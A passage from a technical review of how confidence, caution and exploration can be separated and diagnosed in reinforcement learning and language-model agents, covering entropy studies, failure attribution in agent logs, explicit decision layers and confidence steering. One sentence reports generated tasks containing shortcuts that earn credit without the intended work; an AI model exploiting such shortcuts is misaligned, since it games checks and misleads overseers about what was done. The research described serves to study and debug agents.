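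The harm penalty λ also depends on the training environment. If nearly every folder in training had a backup, harm would stay under the limit and λ could fall to zero. The agent would then have no reason to spare folders without a backup, even though the designer's limit hadn't changed. An engineer therefore has to check both λ and L to judge how cautious the agent is. If the agent has separate values for reward and harm, the engineer can also change λ and see how the agent's choices would change. Changing λ after training has no effect if the agent has only a trained policy, because λ has already shaped the network.

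Another way is to have the agent judge an action by its worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk is the average result in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 10%. Suppose deleting now gives +5 with probability 95% and −20 with probability 5%, and checking first always gives +3. Deleting now is better on average, at 3.75. But in its worst 10% of cases, half the results are −20 and half are +5, which averages −7.5. An agent that uses this measure therefore checks first.

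Conditional value at risk separates caution from confidence fairly cleanly for a single decision. The agent learns how likely each outcome is, and the designer chooses what share of the worst outcomes to consider. But the measure depends on how well the agent estimates rare events. If the agent wrongly put the chance of −20 at 0.5%, its average for the worst 10% would be 3.75 and it would delete the folder. Over many steps, caution and confidence are harder to separate because a more cautious agent will encounter different outcomes.

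Caution can also prevent an agent from learning. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) describes controllers that act less when they are uncertain, and so may never gather the evidence that would make them more certain.

### One number for both confidence and exploration

In much of today's training of language models, one number does the work of two parameters. Policy entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its probability over its possible actions:

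H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of action a. Entropy is zero when the agent always does the same thing, and highest when all its actions are equally likely. For a language model, the actions are usually the next pieces of text, and researchers average the entropy over a whole response.

Researchers use entropy both to monitor training and to control it. verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of that training library's documentation, links a sharp drop in entropy to overconfidence. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) treats entropy as a sign of exploration and adds an entropy-based term to the training signal.

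The softmax rule shows why these two uses conflict. In the earlier example without a bonus, the agent expected 1 more unit of reward from deleting than from checking, and the temperature was 1, which gives an entropy of 0.58. The entropy drops to 0.37 if the difference in expected reward doubles or if the temperature halves, so we can't tell from entropy alone whether the agent's estimates favour deletion more strongly or the agent is exploring less.

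Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied this drop in eleven models that learned from problems with checkable answers. In the first twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The results fitted the formula

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where R is performance and a and b are constants fitted to the data. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches its ceiling of b − a. Lowering entropy from 1 to 0.5 raises R by 1.07a, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0 raises it by only 0.65a. Cui and colleagues concluded that models trade entropy for performance and stop improving when it runs out.

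The formula comes from runs in which nobody controlled entropy. Entropy fell and performance rose as training went on, so the two were collinear. To learn whether one affects the other, researchers have to change entropy separately.

When they do, the formula no longer holds. Cui and colleagues' own method, KL-Cov, restricts the updates that reduce entropy most. According to verl, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary training did after entropy levelled off under ordinary training. It also raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8% to 52.2%.

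In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) held a model's entropy close to its starting level. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. Entropy did not predict performance consistently across tasks. Its correlation with average accuracy was 0.42 on that competition, 0.63 on an instruction-following test, and −0.89 on a coding benchmark.

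Jin and colleagues also found that changing the exploration parameter changes the model's confidence. Ordinary training made the model assign higher probabilities to both right and wrong responses, and narrowed the gap between them. A bonus for entropy, used to encourage exploration, reduced this overconfidence, and a penalty for entropy made it worse. Entropy also depended on how varied the training problems were and on limits on the size of each update, so entropy can fall without a change in any of the four control parameters.

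### What a fall in entropy can mean

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy of a model's complete responses into three parts:

H = H(right or wrong) + P(right) · H(right responses) + P(wrong) · H(wrong responses).

The first part is uncertainty about whether the model will succeed. The others measure the variety among its correct responses and among its incorrect ones. Two very different changes can produce almost the same fall in entropy. In the following example, all correct responses are equally likely to occur, and so are all incorrect ones.

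| Model | Share right | Different right responses | Different wrong responses | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 4 | 16 | 2.77 |
| After removing errors | 90% | 4 | 16 | 1.85 |
| After losing right responses | 50% | 1 | 10 | 1.84 |

The second model has improved a great deal. The third model is right no more often than before, and it now succeeds in only one of the four ways it did before.

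Yu and colleagues trained models of two sizes with six methods and found that entropy did not predict which would be most accurate. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet its models solved 61% and 71% of the problems in a mathematics test. In all twelve trained models, failed attempts had higher entropy than successful ones, and the difference was statistically clear in ten. High entropy can therefore mean that a model is making varied mistakes. Yu and colleagues ran each method only once per model size, so another run could change the methods' rankings.

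In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose "effective entropy", which uses the same sum as ordinary entropy but leaves out every wrong response. In the example above, it rises from 1.04 to 1.34 when the model removes errors and falls to 0.35 when it loses right responses. Training with a bonus for effective entropy raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. But as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, effective entropy still depends on both how often the model is right and how varied its right responses are. A model that was right half the time, in seven equally likely ways, would score 1.32, almost the same as the model that is right 90% of the time in four ways.

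Raising entropy does not reliably produce useful exploration either. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a simple entropy bonus often makes entropy rise sharply until the model writes incoherent text. In *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026), models that entered reinforcement learning with different entropy levels had final scores within 1.1 percentage points of each other when given sixteen attempts per problem.

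When an agent acts over many steps, its policy also affects which situations it meets, so its entropy could be high because it explores more or because it keeps getting into confusing situations. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), which studies agents that work through a computer's command line, therefore also measures every model's entropy on the same 200 recorded runs. This removes the effect of the situations but still doesn't separate confidence from exploration. In that study, the model with the highest entropy did worse than another model when both had sixteen attempts per task.

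A failure in Yu and colleagues' experiments shows which other readings can help. Late in training, one model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer had dropped from 95.2% to 1%. Because nearly every attempt failed, most updates gave the model no signal about which attempts were better, which probably kept it from recovering. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to this kind of training, Verma (2026) similarly advises checking the spread of rewards and the length of responses as well as entropy when a model's entropy collapses and then explodes.

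## Are language-model agents easier to debug with an explicit decision layer?

Most language-model agents have no explicit decision layer. When one fails, an engineer has to find the mistake in a log of messages, tool calls and results before asking which control parameter caused it.

### Finding the faulty step in a log

Researchers score methods for this task on step accuracy and agent accuracy. Step accuracy is how often a method identifies the exact step whose error made the run fail. Agent accuracy is how often it identifies the responsible agent in a team. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because one agent may act many times in a run.

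Zhang and colleagues, whose work on fault signatures appeared earlier, also measured how well GPT-5.5 does this job.

| Method | Magentic-One: right step | Magentic-One: right agent | BFCL: right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 13.6% | 46.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.5, whole log at once | 31.5% | 46.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.5, one step at a time | 3.7% | 51.9% | 9.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 39.3% | 61.9% | 37.5% |

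GPT-5.5, given the whole log, identified the right agent no more often than random guessing. The method in the last row learns from successful runs how each stage normally depends on earlier ones, then looks for the stage where a disturbance would best explain everything unusual that follows. It still misses the faulty step about 60% of the time.

On another benchmark, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 found the right step in 2–4% of runs when they read the raw log. Turning the log into a structured graph of steps raised this to 28–31%, and raised accuracy at naming the type of failure from 18–21% to 42–46%.

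Vague labels explain only part of the difficulty, since people can often agree on which step was faulty. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the faulty step in customer-service runs of about 29 steps and coding runs of about 120. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for coding.

A high benchmark score can also be misleading. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), models fine-tuned on labels from the Who&When Pro benchmark beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points. They had learned to look for where one agent's written reasoning stopped, and adding more reasoning after that place lowered their scores by up to 99 points. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro consists of 12,326 failures that its makers produced by injecting one error into each successful run.

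### One symptom, many origins

Identifying the step where an error entered may not reveal what went wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to where the error entered. For each error, they recorded the phase of work, such as planning or checking, and what the error first corrupted, such as the agent's plan or the messages between agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run.

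They then compared these origins with ten common labels for symptoms. Each label covered between 4 and 11 different origins. Of the 44 runs labeled "incorrect verification", 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabricated fact, 6 with a garbled handoff between agents, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with defective instructions. A stricter threshold for accepting an answer might stop some of the fabrications, but it wouldn't help a verifier that was checking the solution to the wrong task.

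In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, the agent received the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19 it acknowledged the evidence and carried on. Those 19 look like cases of too much commitment, but an agent that thought the evidence was weak, or that required too little evidence before acting, could produce the same log.

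Claude, a language model, did the annotation for this study, and Wang and colleagues have no figures for how much people would agree with it. Where human labels existed, the step Claude chose as the origin of the failure was within one step of the human choice in 59% of runs. The human labels also have problems. In 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs in the Who&When benchmark, the model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator, and in 25 of these the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures.

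### Testing a suspected cause

An explanation of a failure based on one log is a guess until someone tests it. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests such explanations with new executable tasks. For example, an agent might compute a total from a spreadsheet and stop without saving the report. A language model reads the log and proposes what the mistake was, what condition triggers it and what action would have corrected it. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change the surroundings, such as a database query whose result must go into a file of another format. The same agent attempts these tasks, and a model judges whether the agent repeats the mistake.

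When a task has at least three sibling tasks, a mistake that recurs in two thirds of them counts as a habit of the agent, and one that recurs in none counts as specific to the original task.

The tasks themselves need testing, since a broken task can make an agent fail. For each task, the reference solution must pass and doing nothing must fail. In 1,451 attempts to build a task, these checks rejected 349 candidates, and a reviewing model rejected 638 of those that passed. The problem the model found most often was a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work.

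Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations, 94 of which had enough sibling runs to judge. For 48 explanations, the mistake recurred in no sibling run. For 26 it recurred in some, and for 20 it recurred often enough to count as a habit. About half of the 94 explanations therefore gained no support beyond the run that suggested them.

Avoiding a mistake on sibling tasks doesn't prove that an agent has no habit of making it, because some habits show up only occasionally. If an agent makes a mistake in 10% of attempts and gets three attempts at each of three sibling tasks, it has a 39% chance of avoiding the mistake in all nine. The test would then wrongly attribute the mistake to the original task.

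ProbeAgent's explanations describe mistakes, such as planning an action and never taking it, rather than control parameters, but the method could be adapted to cover them. For the disk-cleaning agent, the files could be more valuable in one set of siblings, with the evidence for a backup unchanged. In another set, the backup could be quicker to check. An agent that ignores the first change but responds to the second probably has a different fault from one that does the reverse.

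### Sun's calendar experiment

Sun tests most directly whether separation makes a language-model agent easier to debug. The design splits an agent into the signals, rule and execution described earlier, and logs each part's output.

In the first experiment, the agent had to book a meeting and needed the date, start time, duration and attendees. Requests left out between zero and four of these, or replaced one with something vague such as "Jack's usual slot". The agent had six turns to ask questions or try to make the booking.

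In the split agent, a language model marked which of four details the user had given, and ordinary code computed the share given. The rule was to book if all four were present and otherwise to ask for everything missing. After a failed booking, the split agent always had to ask a question. The unsplit agent chose between asking and booking in a single model call. Sun ran each of eight scenarios ten times with IBM's small Granite 4 model, then repeated the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

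| Missing details | Granite, unsplit | Granite, split | Llama, unsplit | Llama, split | Llama, split and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 45% | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

The most useful result for diagnosis is Llama's 75% success rate when one detail was missing. In the failed runs, the log showed the correct sufficiency score, 0.75, and correctly listed the duration as the missing detail. The rule also correctly called for a question, but the question was about the date and time. The fault was in the component that wrote the question. Success rose to 100% after Sun instructed that component to ask only about the listed details and changed nothing else.

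An execution error caused the pointless question, so adjusting confidence or caution would not have helped. An engineer who saw only the question might have blamed poor judgement about what was missing. With the log, the engineer could rule out both that and a bad threshold.

All of the failures counted in the 75% figure came from one scenario, in which the agent failed in 5 of 10 runs before the repair and in none after it. If the repair had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear about 3% of the time. The matching log entries are stronger evidence for the diagnosis than these numbers are.

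Another failure remained after the repair. When the user asked for a meeting with "the usual team", the first component marked the attendees as known, and the agent copied the phrase into the booking. The failure came from this incorrect signal, which was again visible in the log.

The gap between the split and unsplit agents is harder to interpret. The split agent was also forbidden to retry after a failed booking, kept a permanent record of confirmed details, and asked for all missing details at once. Its instructions gave "Jack's usual slot" as an example of an unusable date, the exact phrase used in one of the test requests. The unsplit agent had only a short prompt. Some of the improvement probably came from these additions rather than the separation.

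### Two signals, separate and coupled

In Sun's second experiment, the agent had to find one person among 200 from a partial description. It could ask for another attribute, visit a candidate, or reject the candidate it had just visited and try someone else. The experiment used two signals, sufficiency and correctness. Sufficiency was 1 divided by the number of remaining candidates. Correctness was an estimate of whether the visited person was the right one, based on how common that person's other attributes were among the remaining candidates.

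In one condition, the first person visited was always a decoy with a unique profile. Rejecting the decoy lowered correctness but ruled out nobody else, so the signals stayed separate. In the coupled condition, the decoy shared an attribute with another candidate, and rejecting the decoy ruled out both. A single visit lowered correctness and raised sufficiency from 0.20 to 0.33, because the pool shrank from five people to three. Each agent had 20 runs in each condition.

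| Agent | Separate signals | Coupled signals |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps trying candidates, never asks | 65% | 60% |
| Unsplit | 95% | 35% |
| Unsplit, with the policy described in its prompt | 100% | 35% |
| Split | 100% | 100% |

When the signals were separate, describing the policy in the prompt worked as well as implementing it in code. The large gap in the coupled condition is not a fair comparison of the two designs, because the agents also differed in what they knew. Sun explains that the split agent knew the pool had shrunk, while the unsplit agents did not learn this in time for their next action. An appendix says they saw the new count one turn later but had already wasted a turn. Sun had also added ten people to the data specifically to make the pool shrink this way.

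Because the rule is explicit, a reader can check what the coupling did, which nobody could do for an agent that decides inside a single model call. After the decoy fails, the published rule compares sufficiency with a threshold of 0.4, and its output also depends on how many turns are left. Both 0.20 and 0.33 are below the threshold, so the rule gives the same next action with either value. The elimination helped by shortening the list of people to visit, not by changing the decision.

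In the separate condition, the published trace doesn't match Sun's description. Sun writes that after rejecting the decoy, the agent asks for another attribute because many candidates remain. In the trace, the agent asks two questions first, visits the decoy when only two candidates are left, and then tries the other one. The run therefore doesn't show that the same low correctness leads to a different action when sufficiency is low, which the condition was meant to demonstrate.

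### When the judgement is right and the action is wrong

In the third experiment, the agent had to decide when to stop searching for information. For each of 150 questions, it started with three passages of text and could fetch more, up to nine. It succeeded if the answer appeared in the passages it had when it stopped. For the 50 "medium" questions, the right passage was not among the first three, but the agent could fetch it.

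Three split agents used the same rule of stopping when the sufficiency signal reached 0.8, and differed only in the signal. One used a language model's judgement of whether the passages contained the answer, another used the similarity between the question and the passages, and the third combined the two.

| Agent | Success on medium questions | Extra fetches per easy question |
|---|---|---|
| Unsplit | 14% | 0.10 |
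| Split, model's judgement | 88% | 0.62 |
| Split, similarity | 90% | 1.12 |
| Split, combined | 94% | 0.84 |

Sun's text gives 12% and 86% for the first two rows, and an appendix gives 88% for the last row at the same settings. These discrepancies are much smaller than the gap between split and unsplit agents, but they are as large as the differences among the three signals, so the ranking of the signals is uncertain.

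In 28 of the unsplit agent's 44 failures on medium questions, the model wrote that the passages did not contain the answer and then stopped anyway. The written judgement was correct but the agent did not act on it, so better calibration would not have fixed these failures. A rule in code makes the agent's action depend on the judgement.

The success rate, however, mostly rewards fetching, because an agent that always fetched all nine passages would have succeeded on every easy and medium question. The unsplit agent almost never fetched anything, and an instruction to fetch more when in doubt might have closed much of the gap. Sun also found the fault by reading the reasons that the unsplit agent wrote in its log, so this diagnosis did not require a decision layer.

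The split design made it much easier to study caution alone. Because the log contained the signal from every round, Sun could change the threshold afterwards and work out what the agent would have done without rerunning the models. For the combined signal, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased success on medium questions from 78% to 92% and extra fetches per easy question from 0.66 to 1.16. Confidence was identical in both cases, so caution accounted for the whole difference.

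The log also made it possible to separate failures that need different repairs. All three of the combined agent's failures on medium questions came from overconfidence, with both signals too high. In 40 of its 41 failures on hard questions, the right passage was never available to the agent, so no signal or threshold could have helped.

Sun's experiments used small models and between 10 and 50 runs per condition. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found the same split between judgement and action in a larger study with newer models, *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. They tested models that pick an agent's next action from a list without writing anything, and used the reasoning model GPT-6.1 for comparison. For each of 19,663 situations, they asked for the next action and, separately, for facts such as whether the last action had worked.

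| System | All facts right | Wrong action when all facts right | Wrong action when a fact was wrong | Share of wrong actions with all facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 94% | 11% | 30% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89% | 17% | 32% | 81% |
| JEV | 83% | 21% | 38% | 73% |
| Kev-9B | 60% | 31% | 48% | 49% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the last column, which shows that most wrong actions by the best systems follow a correct reading. This is partly because these systems seldom misread anything, so few of their errors can come from misreading. The middle columns show that misreading a fact still makes a wrong action much more likely.

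When an agent acts wrongly after answering the factual questions correctly, the decision may be at fault, or the questions may have left out something important. Li and colleagues therefore propose a test of the questions that doesn't involve the model. They group all the situations that have the same correct answers. The questions pass if some action is right in every situation in the group, which means they cover enough to support a diagnosis. For the disk-cleaning agent, "Is there a backup?" would fail the test if two folders both had backups but another program was writing to one of them.

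In generated situations that passed the test, some models read every fact correctly and always chose the right action when given only the facts. Their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to find the facts in a log and choose an action at the same time. When code applied the rule to the models' own answers, accuracy was between 96% and 100%. This is strong evidence for using an explicit decision layer when a few known facts determine the right action.

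In more realistic situations, giving the models the correct facts added at most 7 points for all but two systems. In one simulated household, telling JEV its next sub-goal added 16 points, while no set of facts added more than 5. A designer can put the choice of sub-goal into a simple rule only if they can write down how to make it.

Explicit control may also help by making failures repeatable. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, studied agents that diagnose faults in large computer systems. With ordinary agents, even the best model found the right cause in at least one run for 89% of cases, but in most runs for only 74%. The researchers moved the search order and the record of beliefs into a fixed program, and left the model to judge whether each component was a cause, a symptom or healthy. A score based on the majority of runs rose sevenfold on average.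 The new design also changed how much information the model saw at once and let it revise earlier beliefs, so the gain can't be credited to separation alone.

### Measuring one quantity at a time

Other researchers have worked on a single control parameter, such as confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training an agent to state, at every step, the probability that the whole run will succeed. The training rewarded probabilities that matched the outcomes. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

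Most of that improvement came from recognising difficult tasks. The agent's readings predicted from the first step which tasks it would fail, but were much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A low reading is therefore a reason to hand the task to a person, but it gives little information about what is going wrong in a particular run. Here the agent writes the readings as numbers in its text, but researchers can also try to read such signals from a network's internal activity.

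Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, measured exploration from actions alone. Their agents moved around a grid, seeing only which neighbouring squares they could enter. Some squares held tasks, which an agent could complete only after finishing any prerequisite tasks. At each step, the map determined what a sensible agent would head for.

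| Situation | Sensible destinations | A bad move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No known task is ready | Any unvisited square | Exploration error |
| The final task is ready | The final task | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, no squares left to discover | Any ready task | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, squares left to discover | Either kind | Both errors |

A move is bad if it brings the agent no closer to any sensible destination. With several destinations, an agent could wander back and forth forever while always getting closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also compute a staleness score,

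S = c + e + n,

from the agent's path since it last made progress. Here c is the number of loops in the path, e counts how often the agent has used the same connection more than twice, and n counts how often it has visited the same square more than twice. A move that increases S is also bad.

Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error accounted for 95% of the variation in success, and the logarithm of the exploitation error for less than 1%. The first figure is partly expected, because an agent can't complete tasks it never finds.

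The measure responds selectively. Of four prompts, the one telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration produced the lowest exploration error, and the one telling it to use what it already knew produced the lowest exploitation error. But a bad move can have causes other than a low weight on exploration. When the harness gave GPT-4.1 an organised list of what it had already seen, its exploration error fell from 0.30 to 0.05, its exploitation error fell from 0.16 to 0.04, and its success rate rose from 63% to 93%. Poor record-keeping had probably caused much of what looked like poor exploration.

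In the situation in the table's last row, every bad move adds to both errors, so the two counts are collinear. An engineer can tell them apart only in the other three situations.

### When to act, check or stop

Caution and exploration both affect whether an agent acts, gathers more evidence or gives up. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) puts this decision in a separate layer between the agent and its tools. In its main example, which is similar to the disk-cleaning one, an agent remembers that a folder holds temporary files, but someone may have since started using it for shared results.

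The layer lists the states of the world that could affect whether deleting the folder is safe. It scores how badly each one fits the evidence and discards those that fit worst. The agent may delete the folder only if deletion is safe in every remaining state. Otherwise, the layer picks a harmless check that could rule out the states in which deletion is unsafe, such as finding out who owns the folder. If no check is worthwhile, the agent postpones the deletion, asks a person or gives up.

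The designer sets α, the acceptable probability of discarding the true state. A lower α means more caution, because the layer keeps more states. If β is the probability that the true state was never on the list, then

P(unsafe action) ≤ α + β.

The second term covers Kaur and colleagues' objection about questions that the agent never considers, and better calibration does nothing to reduce it.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the design in a simulator without a language model.

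| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Gave up | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-fitting state | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0 |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

These results separate the effects of caution and exploration more clearly than most results do. The strict rule for acting removed nearly all the unsafe actions but left the agent unable to finish half its tasks. Adding checks let the agent finish those tasks again and hardly changed the rate of unsafe actions.

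The separation works in one direction only, so the design is triangular in the sense used earlier. Lowering α from 10% to 1% reduced unsafe actions from 4.8% to 0.6%, but it also raised the average number of checks from 0.50 to 0.68, because the agent had more possibilities to rule out. An engineer who sees more checks should therefore look at the rate of unsafe actions before concluding that the exploration setting has changed.

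The layer's log also helps distinguish four kinds of fault, each of which needs a different repair: the true state was missing from the list, the scoring eliminated it, the safety rules were wrong, or the agent chose unhelpful checks. But in the simulator, every situation had three to six possible states, and every check gave a reliable answer. Listing the possible states of a real file system would be much harder. When the simulator left out the true state 10% of the time, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%.

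*Risk-Controlled Commitment in Instruction-Following Agents* (ICML 2026) tested a simpler rule with real language models. An agent in a grid world received instructions, some ambiguous or contradictory, and had to decide whether to act on its interpretation. The researchers used one set of instructions to choose a threshold that should keep wrong actions on unclear instructions below 5%. On new instructions, the threshold met this target for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama. A designer who changes the model therefore can't assume that the same threshold will produce the same degree of caution.

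The study also tested a version in which the model controlled every step, which used orders of magnitude more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The agent got no better at deciding when to act, so the extra computation did not replace a rule for when to abstain.

### One dial for effort

Commercial models usually give developers a single effort setting instead of separate controls. OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 describes a reasoning-effort setting that controls both how hard the model thinks and how readily it calls tools. Anthropic introduced a similar effort setting with Claude Opus 4.5 the same year. According to its documentation, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls at lower effort and to act without first explaining its plan.

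Such a setting can affect at least three of the four control parameters. Longer thinking may change the agent's estimates and therefore its confidence. More tool calls mean more exploration. A model that goes straight to the action may also have required less evidence, which would look like too little caution.

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent deletes a folder at low effort, but at high effort it checks the backup server and leaves the folder alone. The engineer now has a setting that works for this folder, but doesn't know why the agent failed at low effort. At high effort, the agent may have corrected an inflated estimate, put more weight on checking, or applied a stricter standard before deleting. Trying more effort levels would not show which change mattered if all three occurred together each time.

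An engineer can learn more by keeping the effort fixed and changing one thing outside the model. For example, the harness could automatically give the agent the backup server's response, so the agent doesn't need to explore. If the agent still deletes a folder after reading that no backup exists, too little exploration can't be the cause.

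## Do networks trained end to end form separate control signals?

Training may produce separate control signals that nobody designed. If it does, the case for building them in is weaker, because an engineer could train an agent purely for performance and read its confidence or caution from the network afterwards. But to diagnose and repair failures, the engineer also needs each signal to affect what the agent does, and needs to be able to change it without changing the others.

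### Probes and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its internal activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of those numbers, that researchers fit to predict something such as the model's confidence. If the probe predicts well, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. For example, Sanyal's second agent had a clear sensation signal that did not affect its caution.

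Activation steering tests whether a signal affects a model's behaviour. Researchers typically record the model's internal activity in two sets of cases, such as confident and unsure answers, and subtract one average from the other to get a vector v. They then replace the activity x with x + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength, and see whether its behaviour changes. The vector can also include other differences between the two sets, such as a greater readiness to answer in the confident cases.

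### Confidence and the decision to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the most detailed test of this kind for confidence. The models answered four-option factual questions in four phases.

| Phase | What the model did | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answered 1,000 questions and could not abstain | Measure confidence before abstaining is possible |
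| 2 | Answered the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain | Estimate the model's own threshold |
| 3 | Answered 500 of the questions while researchers steered its activity | Test whether confidence affects abstention |
| 4 | Answered with instructions to abstain below a stated confidence | Test whether a stated threshold affects abstention |

The main results for phases 1, 2 and 4 come from GPT-4o. Phase 3 required access to internal activity, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, rescaled to match how often such answers were right.

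GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in phase 1. In phase 2 it abstained on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its behaviour roughly followed

P(abstain) = σ((0.77 − c)/0.2),

where c is its confidence from phase 1. GPT-4o therefore abstained half the time when its confidence was 77%. With a softness of 20 percentage points, it would still abstain 27% of the time at 97% confidence, and would answer 27% of the time at 57%. Confidence had about ten times as much influence on the prediction as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant information.

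GPT-4o's 77% threshold may depend on the prompt. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one, and advised the model to be safe rather than sorry.

In phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues built a steering vector from 25 confident and 25 unsure cases. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The table shows the results at the strongest steering settings in each direction. Its last two rows are calculated from the reported abstention rates and accuracy.

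| Share of all questions | Steered towards low confidence | Steered towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Right | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong | 14% | 43% |

Steering gave Gemma no new knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% because it answered questions it would otherwise have skipped.

### Did steering change confidence or caution?

Gemma could have abstained less because its confidence rose or because its threshold fell. This is the same ambiguity as with overconfidence and low caution in the disk-cleaning agent. Kumaran and colleagues tried to resolve it with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. They used two such quantities:

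- **Confidence.** How much steering widened the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining.
- **Decision rule.** How much steering changed the chance of abstaining at a given level of confidence.

The first accounted for 67.1% of the effect and the second for 26.2%. There was also a direct effect that passed through neither. The percentages are not shares of a whole, because the statistical model is nonlinear. On the scale of the analysis, the three parts were −0.55, −0.22 and −0.32, which sum to −1.09, while the total effect was −0.82.

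An engineer who used this vector to correct overconfidence would therefore also change the decision rule. A second vector that affected confidence and the decision rule in a different proportion could correct for this. The researchers did not build a vector for caution, so we don't know whether it would affect them in a different proportion or the same one.

The 67.1% may also overstate the role of confidence. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best answer. The gap used to measure confidence is therefore almost the same thing as the decision. A lower threshold would widen it just as higher confidence would.

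The steering vector has the same problem, because the researchers used that gap to choose the confident and unsure cases. The probability of abstaining averaged 0.12 in the confident cases and 0.27 in the unsure ones. Phase 3 is strong evidence that internal activity related to confidence affects whether Gemma answers, but weaker evidence that the model's confidence and caution are separate.

Phase 4 gives better evidence of separation, since GPT-4o's earlier confidence and the instructed threshold both helped predict abstention. But neither model followed the threshold exactly. If they had, one percentage point of confidence would have offset one point of instructed threshold, but it offset 1.80 points in GPT-4o and only 0.66 in Gemma. The original instruction also had little effect on Gemma, which abstained often only when given the most effective of the 20 paraphrases the researchers tried.

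### More than one kind of confidence

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its phase 1 answers in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These verbal ratings correlated only weakly with the probability-based measure, with coefficients of about 0.3 to 0.4.

Verbal confidence ratings were worse than probability-based confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Still, in all four models tested, using both measures predicted abstention better than using either alone. A probe of Gemma's activity just before it answered explained 58% of the variation in probability-based confidence and 39% of the variation in verbal confidence. After accounting for this activity, neither measure added much to predictions of the other. The researchers concluded that each measure captures part of a richer internal state.

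This complicates diagnosis because "confidence" in a trained network may not be a single number. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent's probabilities correctly give an 80% chance that a backup exists, but its self-assessment is "Almost certain". If the log contains only the 80% figure, an engineer would rule out overconfidence and might wrongly blame the threshold.

### Detecting that an agent has settled

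Kumaran and colleagues' models gave one answer at a time, whereas agents work over many steps. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for internal signs that an agent has settled on a course. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions, which it answered by searching for and retrieving documents. For each question, they measured how similar the model's internal activity at step 4 was across the runs, and how much the runs varied in length.

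Questions with more similar activity had more consistent runs. The correlation between similarity and variation in length was −0.35. It was −0.65 for Qwen and −0.36 for Phi-3 on the same questions. When Llama answered a different set of questions, the correlation reached −0.83 at step 3.

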